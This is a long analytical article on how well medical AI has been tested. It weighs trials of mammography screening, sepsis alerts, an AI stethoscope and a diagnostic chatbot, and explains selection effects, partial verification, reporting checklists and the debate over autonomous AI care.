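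Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women attending routine breast screening either to have their mammograms read with AI support or to have them read by two radiologists, as usual. The AI sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial compared radiologists with AI to radiologists without it and did not test AI alone.

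AI support raised the number of cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. False positives did not rise significantly.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening misses fewer, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and detecting them raises the count without helping the women. Missed cancers can't be counted on the day of the screening, because nobody takes a biopsy from a woman whose mammogram looks normal. They come to light later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. A missed breast cancer that keeps growing will eventually cause symptoms, whereas a chatbot's false reassurance often goes unnoticed.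 *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening and that more of the women who have them die.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported this result for MASAI in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

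| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that screening with AI support was not much worse than usual screening, and decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the worst plausible result falls just inside the limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The trial can't support that, because the true effect could range from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. It does support the claim that radiologists can do 44% less reading without many more interval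 cancers, which is valuable wherever radiologists are scarce.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is a weaker result than it looks. Here the missed cases are the interval cancers:

with AI: 339 ÷ (339 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 264 ÷ (264 + 93) = 73.9%.

These counts are approximate because they come from the rounded rates in the table. Screening with AI caught about 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Even at the favourable end of the 95% interval, the fall was about 33. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Catching them early helps patients if the cancers would have been more advanced by then, but harms them if the cancers would never have caused problems. The expert panel notes that most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign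 of real benefit. The next screening round should provide better evidence, because fewer tumours should turn up in the AI group if AI found these ones early.

Interval cancers also looked somewhat less dangerous with AI. In the AI group, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 were at least stage T2 (larger tumours), compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and the counts don't show that fewer women will die. Even so, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, names breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas where AI has the strongest evidence of benefit.

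### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes from the hospital record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

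Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised an alert for 6,971 patients, of whom 843 (12%) had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case.

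An alert is most useful when the doctors have not yet acted. The model flagged only 183 cases of sepsis in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time. That is 38 alerts for every case in which the model might have improved on the doctors' care.

Epic replied that hospitals should set the alert threshold higher. That would have reduced false alarms but left even more sepsis undetected. It would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

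In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the large gap between the two sets of figures to how Epic defined sepsis. He explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. By that standard, a model gets credit for spotting sepsis that a doctor has already spotted, although hospitals buy warning systems to learn about the cases their doctors have missed. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two teams had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

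A later Michigan study tested the same weakness more directly by using only data from before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. The model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its predictions had partly depended on the doctors' own suspicions, much as o1's could depend on the notes of emergency staff.

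Michigan's result did not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model matched Epic's figure in at least one hospital and did worse than chance in at least one other.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems, including Michigan's. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. This time the independent results broadly matched Epic's own, which were 0.83 to 0.86. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before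 a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to assess sepsis.

The new version still produces many false alarms because sepsis is uncommon. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients analysed had it. A threshold that catches 60% of cases would flag about 25 of the 41, along with roughly 163 of the 959 patients without sepsis, so only 13% of the flags would be right. The analysis also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

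The new model's accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, so clinicians could not see or react to its scores. Across three standard definitions, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when only scores from before the first lactate order were counted. Some of the new version's accuracy may therefore still come from doctors already suspecting sepsis.

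In August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version of the alert. The Michigan and Massachusetts studies measured accuracy, not deaths, so they don't show whether the old alert harmed patients or whether the new one saves them. Wong, Currey and colleagues call for research on mortality.

### GP at Hand's young patients

Babylon, the company behind the 2018 exam claim, also ran a National Health Service (NHS) practice in London called GP at Hand. Patients could use a symptom checker and book a video or phone consultation with a GP at any hour, usually within two hours. Babylon's *GP at hand London launch* claimed that each AI triage saved the NHS more than £8.50, based on reports from users of another Babylon app.

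The NHS commissioned an independent evaluation of Babylon's practice, published in May 2019. *Private Video Consultation Services and the Future of Primary Care* (Salisbury, Quigley and colleagues, 2020) summarises its results. Of the practice's patients, 94% were under 45. Those over 70 made up 0.28%, compared with 12% at an average English practice. Patients had to leave their previous GP to join, and Babylon encouraged people who needed frequent face-to-face appointments to register elsewhere.

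A service with mostly young members can look safe and cheap even if its care is no different from anyone else's. The percentages below come from a later study by Babylon employees, but the costs and death rates are invented.

| Age | GP at Hand | Rest of the region | Hospital cost per person | Deaths per 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 3.0% | 21.7% | £300 | 2 |
| 20–39 | 85.5% | 35.5% | £400 | 5 |
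| 40–59 | 10.4% | 27.1% | £700 | 30 |
| 60 and over | 1.1% | 15.7% | £2,000 | 300 |

Suppose that hospital costs and death rates at each age are the same in both groups. Weighted by the share of patients at each age, the average hospital cost is £446 at GP at Hand and £711 elsewhere, and there are 11 deaths per 10,000 patients at GP at Hand and 57 elsewhere. The service appears 37% cheaper and about five times safer solely because of the difference in patients' ages.

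In *The Effect of 24/7, Digital-First, NHS Primary Care on Acute Hospital Spending*, Winward, Patel and colleagues compared hospital spending on GP at Hand's patients with spending on patients of other practices in north-west London. All four researchers worked for Babylon and held share options. They adjusted the comparison using three NHS formulas that estimate how much care a population needs, and the result depended heavily on this adjustment.

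| Adjustment for need, 2019–20 | Apparent saving per patient |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Formula for funding GP practices | 51% |
| Formula for funding local health services | 35% |
| The same formula, fitted to hospital care and to members' actual age and sex | 15% |

The unadjusted figure comes from the paper's totals of £15.9 million for about 57,900 patients at GP at Hand and £1.65 billion for 2.54 million patients in the whole region. The saving shrank from £18.8 million to £3.3 million as the formula more closely matched the people who had joined.

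The remaining 15% could be real, since people who can reach a GP at midnight may have less need of an emergency department. But GP at Hand's patients had fewer long-term conditions than other people of the same age and sex, and the evaluation found that they had used hospitals less than average even before they joined, so Babylon can't have caused that difference. Winward and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding 12% to GP at Hand's costs, a reasonable correction that worked against their employer. They still acknowledge that self-selection may have affected the result and that they cannot infer cause and effect. Babylon (2021) was less cautious in its publicity, calling the savings "an important proof point for our global mission".

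Even a real saving would be weak evidence of the AI's effect, because patients got the symptom checker together with round-the-clock access to human doctors. The evaluation also had no data on health outcomes or on the problems patients came in with, so it could not link the chatbot's advice to later admissions or deaths.

Patients seemed to like GP at Hand. In the evaluation's survey, 71% of respondents rated their care better than at their previous practice, although only 6% of those invited replied. The Health Foundation, a British charity, saw signs that GP at Hand's patients received good care, but cautioned that those patients were very unrepresentative of people who use general practice.

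### The stethoscope that few patients met

Randomisation prevents this kind of self-selection, but it doesn't ensure that doctors use the device. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 British GP practices to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. The stethoscope records the heart's sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds, and its software checks the recording for signs of heart failure, valve disease and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm).

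The first news reports, based on a conference talk, were favourable. StatsChat (2026), a blog about statistics in the news, said the claims could be true but noted that the device would have to beat "a stethoscope together with natural intelligence". In the full results, practices with the device diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.02. The trial found no sign that providing the stethoscopes increased diagnoses.

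In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an announcement from Imperial College London, Medcalf blames the trial's result mainly on doctors' inconsistent use of the device. The announcement also reports that patients examined with the stethoscope had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure as patients who were not. That comparison brings back the selection effect that randomisation had removed, because doctors tend to listen to the hearts of people who are breathless or have swollen ankles, and those people are more likely to have heart failure whichever stethoscope the doctor uses.

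The device also reached too few patients to change the total number of diagnoses measurably. Practices recorded 12,725 examinations among 701,933 registered patients, so fewer than 2% were examined with it. If those patients had twice the usual rate of diagnosis, and the device caused the whole increase, the practices' total would still have risen by less than 2%, which is too little for the trial to have detected. The result is good evidence about the effect of supplying the stethoscope to busy practices, but weak evidence about its effect on a patient when a doctor uses it.

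### Certified software on three written cases

Prof. Valmed, a language model that the European Union has certified as a medical product, also had a neutral result in 2026. Some earlier evidence for language models in rheumatology came from a comparison with older diagnostic software on 60 written cases of rare disease. *Large language models rewrite the diagnostic rheumatology playbook* (Benavent, Roig-Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that general-purpose models named the exact diagnosis in 35% of cases and the older software in 8.9%. This comparison does not show that a model will help a doctor who can already search the internet.

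The ALLIANCE trial tested this with 82 doctors in Germany and Norway. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that doctors using the Prof. Valmed software put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for doctors using their usual resources. The software group took 94 seconds per case and the other group took 206. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that before consulting anything, the two groups had scored 22.2% and 23.3% respectively, so looking things up improved accuracy by about the same amount in both.

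Doctors can buy Prof. Valmed for use with patients, but this trial tested it on three written cases rather than in routine care. The cases came from published reports of uncommon diseases, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. With roughly 120 answers in each group, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is at least 12 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a noticeable improvement or decline.

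Saving almost two minutes per case is a benefit if accuracy stays the same. The doctors' overconfidence is more worrying, because a doctor who is too sure of a diagnosis may not order the test that would correct it. Those who used Prof. Valmed rated their confidence at 57% on average but were right a third of the time.

### Why the mammography trial succeeded

In MASAI, the AI had the same narrow task for every woman. It analysed each mammogram as part of the normal workflow, so its use did not depend on a doctor remembering to pick up a device. A biopsy can also confirm breast cancer, whereas the number of sepsis cases in the Massachusetts study was more than twice as high under one definition as under another.

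Sweden invites all eligible women to screening, and the trial randomly assigned participants to screening with or without AI support, so the women had not sought out an AI service. Some women never attend screening, so the trial did not cover the whole population, but its two groups were comparable. The analysis left out only 19 of the 105,934 women. Doctors in Sweden must report new cancers to a national registry, so researchers can count missed cancers without relying on women to return to the same clinic or answer a telephone call.

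Like MASAI, the stethoscope trial was randomised, and it drew its diagnoses from NHS records covering 1.5 million patients, so its disappointing finding deserves as much weight as MASAI's encouraging one. The trials differed in that the AI in MASAI reached nearly every patient it was meant for.

A public chatbot is much harder to study than an AI that reads mammograms. People decide for themselves whether to use it, ask about anything from a rash to chest pain, and may never tell a doctor what it advised. The success of the MASAI trial is strong evidence for AI support in breast screening, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a system that must first work out what the problem is.

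## Which study designs expose selection effects

Different selection effects call for different study designs, and no design covers them all. The MASAI researchers used Sweden's cancer registry to count the cancers that screening missed, but a registry would not have removed the self-selection at GP at Hand.

| Selection effect | Design that exposes it | What the design still misses |
|---|---|---|
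| Who chooses to use the system | Randomisation | People who would never join a trial |
| Which results get reported | Preregistration for studies, incident reports with a known denominator for products in use | Harms that nobody recognises |
| Which cases enter the test | Consecutive enrolment | People who never reach the clinic |
| Which answers are ever checked | Registry follow-up, or checks on a random sample | Conditions that no registry records |
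| Which inputs are thrown out | Silent running on every case | People who give up before they finish typing |
| Which comparator is picked | Unannounced actors who consult both the AI and ordinary doctors | Illnesses that an actor cannot imitate |
| Who drops out | Registry follow-up | Harm that leaves no official record |
| Which studies are published | Preregistration | Tests that companies never register |
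| Which version gets tested | Platform trial | Versions released since the last results |

### How the designs work

Consecutive enrolment means including every eligible patient who arrives during a set period, so that researchers can't skip the confusing ones. It prevents selection only if researchers start counting where patients arrive. Microsoft's 304 NEJM cases were consecutive, but the journal's editors had already chosen them. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult came closer to that standard. Agweyu and colleagues report that research assistants screened 17,626 patients, of whom 10,913 were eligible and 322 declined to take part. The trial excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency care, so it provides little evidence about emergencies.

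In a silent trial, the AI analyses every new case at a clinic, but staff cannot see its output, so it can't affect care. *The silent trial* describes a model meant to identify infants whose kidneys were swollen because of a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The developers found that the new infants differed in age and in which kidney had the blockage, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further groups of patients.

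Many silent trials don't establish what was wrong with the patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC, and far fewer checked the AI's output against clinical findings on the spot. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says there are no clear guidelines for such trials.

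A silent test also can't show how people would react to the AI's output, because they don't see it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent test in the NHS and counts the absence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, as a safety advantage. This is an advantage during the test, but the bias could appear as soon as radiologists see the results. A chatbot company could run a new version silently on people's live conversations with the old one, but the new version couldn't ask its own questions.

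Researchers can also send actors to clinics unannounced with a scripted illness, so that doctors treat them as ordinary patients. Every adviser then faces the same case, and the researchers know the right answer. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians* describes such an experiment in China, with scripts for asthma and angina. The researchers checked whether the order of the two consultations mattered, since an actor who has just answered a doctor's questions might give the chatbot a better history. They also compared the doctors in Henan province with those in the rest of China, which matters because an unusually weak group of doctors would make the AI look better by comparison. However, actors can't fake physical signs such as a heart murmur, and two scripts cover very little of medicine.

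Randomisation stops patients and doctors from choosing who gets the AI, but it doesn't keep the groups separate afterwards. In the Kenya study, the researchers had to exclude 306 patients who saw officers from both groups. A configuration error also gave some officers in the comparison group temporary access to AI Consult.

A preregistered study has a public plan, filed in advance, that names its main outcome and analysis. The plan matters because a study with many measures will often produce a striking result by luck. The Kenyan trial made nine comparisons of how officers handled antibiotics, malaria drugs, high blood pressure, diabetes and malnutrition. The only statistically significant difference was that officers with AI Consult classed fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50%, against 54% without it). If the nine measures were independent and the AI affected none of them, the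 chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A critic could make AI Consult look harmful by publishing the diabetes result alone. Agweyu and colleagues suggest a harmless explanation, that the AI had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes.

Public registration also lets outsiders look for studies that were never published. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found that 70 of 86 published trials (81%) reported a positive main result. If researchers had published every positive trial but only half of the others, the share of all trials with positive results would be 70 out of 102, or 69%. Many chatbot studies are not registered. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which tested five chatbots on 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis,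 had no registered protocol. Its researchers say they settled their methods before scoring the answers, but outsiders can't confirm that.

Registry follow-up avoids the losses that come with tracing patients by phone. The Kenyan trial relied on calls and lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. That is under 1% of the total, but treatment failures were rare too. If treatment had failed for all 61 and none of the 29, the failure rates would have been 3.4% with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. In the reverse case, they would have been 2.1% and 2.6%. Neither extreme is plausible. If treatment had failed for a tenth of the lost patients, about five times the usual rate, the AI group would have had only six more failures and the other group three.

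Some harms are too rare for any trial to detect, so someone has to collect reports while the product is in use. Michigan Public quotes Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, as warning that "even AI that's approved can still cause harm". Suppose a company receives 40 confirmed reports of harm from 10 million health conversations, and 120 from the next 10 million, after an update. Dividing reports by conversations gives rates of 4 and 12 per million, which are minimums because many people who are harmed never report it. The increase is a good reason to examine the update, although a news story that prompted more people to report could also explain it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt or retire AI models in routine practice.

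### Checking only some of the answers

Suppose 10,000 people use a triage chatbot, and 200 of them have emergencies. The chatbot sends 120 of the 200 to hospital and tells the other 80 to stay at home, so its true sensitivity is 60%.

Doctors check everyone who goes to hospital. Researchers find out what was wrong with only a tenth of the people who stayed at home, so they discover eight of the 80 missed emergencies. They then calculate a sensitivity of 120 ÷ 128, or 94%. In general,

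apparent sensitivity = s ÷ [s + c(1 − s)],

where s is the true sensitivity and c is the share of people told to stay at home whom the researchers check. If they check none of them, any chatbot that catches at least one emergency will have an apparent sensitivity of 100%.

Partial checking distorts specificity in the opposite direction. Suppose the chatbot also sends 980 of the 9,800 people without emergencies to hospital.

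| | All users | Users who were checked |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 120 | 120 |
| Emergencies told to stay at home | 80 | 8 |
| Others sent to hospital | 980 | 980 |
| Others told to stay at home | 8,820 | 882 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 94% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |

The chatbot now looks excellent at catching emergencies and hopeless at recognising people who can stay at home, and neither is true.

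Researchers can correct for this if they choose the tenth at random, which means following up 890 people who stayed at home. Multiplying the eight missed emergencies in that sample by ten gives 80, and the sensitivity comes out at 60% again. The estimate would still be imprecise, because a random tenth could easily contain anywhere from three to 13 of the missed emergencies, which would put the sensitivity between 80% and 48%.

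The correction fails if the people who get checked are those who went to a doctor because they felt worse. They are more likely than the rest to have had an emergency, so multiplying by ten would overestimate the misses. SymptomAI had this problem because the few users who reported a professional's diagnosis were not a random sample.

### How far design flaws have distorted medical tests

Researchers measured the effect of such flaws long before chatbots existed. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests. They summarised each test's accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio:

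diagnostic odds ratio = (ill people the test catches × healthy people it clears) ÷ (ill people it misses × healthy people it flags).

They then divided the ratio in flawed studies by the ratio in sounder ones. A result above 1 means the flaw made tests look better.

The worst flaw was comparing people already known to be ill with a separate group of healthy people, instead of testing patients whose diagnosis was still in doubt. It made the diagnostic odds ratio 3.0 times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test that is right for 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people has a ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. Tripling that to 48 would make the test appear to be right for about 87% of each group.

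*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* compares these estimates with those that Rutjes and colleagues published in the Canadian Medical Association Journal in 2006. They analysed 487 studies, only one of which had no design deficiencies, and found that comparing severe cases with healthy people made the diagnostic odds ratio 4.9 times as high. That would make the 80% test look 90% accurate. But only five studies had this design, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.6 to 37. The design made one test for bacterial infection look far better than it was, but had a much smaller effect on the apparent accuracy of a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

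A vignette audit of textbook emergencies and obvious colds resembles the flawed design because it leaves out most of the doubtful cases in between. ChatGPT Health, for example, under-triaged less obvious emergencies but no classic ones. This doesn't justify dividing a chatbot's results by three or five, because those averages come from laboratory tests, scans and questionnaires, and the size of the effect varied widely between tests.

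Sometimes the flaw makes little difference. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a genetic test for the bacterium, then repeated the analysis without the four that had used a separate control group. In the remaining five, pooled sensitivity was 80% and specificity was 99%, much the same as before. But the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

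Selection can also make a test look worse. Rutjes and colleagues found that the diagnostic odds ratio was half as high in studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test as in studies that chose patients by symptoms. They suggest that doctors treat the most obvious cases without the test and never order it for people who are clearly well, so the patients who get tested are the hardest to diagnose.

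Another common flaw is to check positive and negative results in different ways. A triage study would have this flaw if people sent to hospital had scans and those told to stay at home got only a phone call. The flaw made the diagnostic odds ratio 2.2 times as high in Lijmer's analysis and 1.6 times as high in Rutjes and colleagues' analysis, although the second figure could have been due to chance.

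Neither team found a consistent effect from leaving some results unchecked. The diagnostic odds ratio can hide such an effect. In the chatbot example, it is 13.5 in both columns even though sensitivity rose from 60% to 94%, because the fall in specificity exactly offset that rise. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives this weakness as a possible reason why both teams missed some kinds of bias.

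Much less is known about how much dropouts distort results. Rutjes (2004), in *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy*, found no evidence on this. Two years later, Rutjes and colleagues could not measure the effect because fewer than half of the studies reported dropouts.

### When the evidence is older than the model

A user can post a testimonial on the day a model comes out, and the Mount Sinai team began its audit two days after ChatGPT Health launched. A trial that follows patients takes much longer. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues submitted their paper in December, and it appeared in June 2026. By then, models stronger than GPT-4o were in wide use.

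The age of the evidence therefore creates a selection effect too. At any time, most evidence about the newest models consists of stories and tests on written cases, while the evidence about patients' health comes from studies of models that people have largely stopped using.

One reply is that old results understate what new models can do. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and call their results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". The reply is clearly right about written cases, since o1 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the same management problems.

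The opposite reply is that a better model might not change what happens to patients. OpenAI made both points in consecutive sentences when it announced the results of Penda's internal study in 2025, saying that models had improved rapidly since the version Penda used and that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor."

The Kenyan results support the second reply, at least for a tool that advises clinicians. The expert panel approved of most of the red-alert advice, but officers seldom followed it in full. Persuading them to act on good advice would probably do more than making the advice slightly better. Treatment failures were also so rare that no model could have improved the main outcome much. A better model might raise fewer pointless alerts, and officers might then pay more attention to the rest, but we can't tell from the GPT-4o trial whether they would.

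The objection that a trial's AI is outdated also applies to favourable results. MASAI screened women in 2021 and 2022, so its AI is older than GPT-4o. Anyone who dismisses the Kenyan trial as out of date but relies on MASAI needs a reason other than age, such as that mammography AI has one fixed task. Safety results don't automatically carry over to a new model, because it may fail on different patients, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did with the two asthma cases.

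A platform trial could shorten the delay. It is a continuing trial with one set of rules, in which researchers add new treatments and drop old ones without starting again. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several COVID-19 treatments at once this way. In an AI version, clinics would randomly assign clinicians to work with no AI, the current model or a newly released one. When another model came out, researchers could add it under the existing approvals and follow-up system. They would compare its patients only with others treated during the same period, since illnesses change with the seasons.

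Sharing a comparison group also reduces the number of patients needed. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 16,000 patients per group, so separate trials of two models would need 64,000 in total, while a platform trial with one shared comparison group would need 48,000.

A platform trial would still be slow. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, and at that pace even a two-group comparison with 32,000 patients would take about nine months. If two good models reduced treatment failure to 1.5% and 1.25%, comparing them directly would require about 102,000 patients, based on the formula behind the earlier estimates. A platform trial could keep up with new models only if it covered many more clinics or used an outcome more common than treatment failure.

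Penda could get a partial answer much sooner by running a new model on the stored notes from the trial and asking the panel to rate its advice. That would show whether the advice had improved, but not whether officers would follow it or patients would recover.

### What the reporting standards require

Three checklists set out what researchers should report about medical AI. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, CHART covers studies that put health questions to chatbots, and DECIDE-AI covers the first small tests of AI in patient care.

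Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, describe how more than 240 people helped to develop it. It adds 18 new or modified items to a 2015 checklist for diagnostic tests in general. Several of the items deal directly with selection effects. Researchers must report:

- whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series, and the rules for excluding both people and data
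- how they handled missing and unclear results, with a diagram that accounts for every participant
- how severe the disease was in those who had it, and what was wrong with those who didn't
- whether the data match the mix of cases expected where the AI will be used
- a full table of the AI's results against the reference standard

Researchers can use a reporting checklist without completing every item. In one copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a team that studied AI analysis of sound recordings left the entries for sample size, registration, protocol and funding blank.

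In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) reviewed 137 papers and found that fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the questions or the number of chat sessions. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out that a chatbot can keep its name while the model behind it changes, so without the date nobody can be sure what the researchers tested. Under the guideline, CHART, researchers should therefore report the model's version and release date, the day and place of each query, the prompts and how they evolved, the reference standard, whether the graders knew which chatbot they were grading, and any harmful answers. They should also publish every response, which makes it much harder to show only the good ones.

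DECIDE-AI is the most useful of the three for studies like the AMIE trial in Boston. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) ask researchers to describe how they recruited both clinicians and patients, how often people used the AI, when they disagreed with it, and what errors and harms occurred. Researchers must also report any change to the system during the study, including its date, reason and effect on the results. A comparison group is optional, because these early studies are usually too small to show that a system works better than normal care.

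The Kenyan trial was larger than the studies DECIDE-AI was written for, but it shows why the rule about changes matters. Agweyu and colleagues identify the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the first patient enrolled on 22 April. Either the label is imprecise or the model changed during the trial.

All three are standards for reporting, and a fully reported study can still be weak. A chatbot audit could meet CHART in full, with every prompt, date and response published, and still include only two emergencies among its cases. Vasey and colleagues warn against treating compliance as a sign of good methods, and Huo and colleagues say that CHART is not a tool for judging quality. CHART also doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, which need other checklists.

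## The case for autonomous AI care and the replies to it

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and the two Khoslas forecast that AI working alone will soon give the best care for some kinds of medical work. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks, from questioning patients to managing chronic disease.
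2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose some of their skill.
3. Once AI alone is better than humans alone, a human who can overrule it makes the results worse.
4. AI alone is therefore likely to give the best care at these tasks, and to be ready for some real clinical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030.

Medical Economics reviewed articles on AI in medicine published since January 2024. Apart from Microsoft's diagnostic puzzles, it lists a test of AMIE in 159 simulated consultations, where physicians gave AMIE favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of cases on a subset of 302. The evidence closest to autonomous care is a 2023 randomised trial in which people with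 type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, adjusting insulin is a narrow task, and regular blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose is wrong.

Two of the four authors stand to gain if regulators accept the argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides online primary care with AI, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in health care companies. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. The American Medical Association (AMA), the essay's most prominent critic, also has a stake, since it represents the doctors AI might replace.

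These interests are a reason to check the authors' choice of evidence, which was inconsistent about old studies. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But they rely on the first GPT-4 trial, whose model is also long out of date, to show that doctors make AI perform worse.

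### Does a doctor make a better system worse?

The essay supports that claim mainly with *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

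| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| People alone, in tasks where people beat AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, in tasks where AI beat people | −0.54 |

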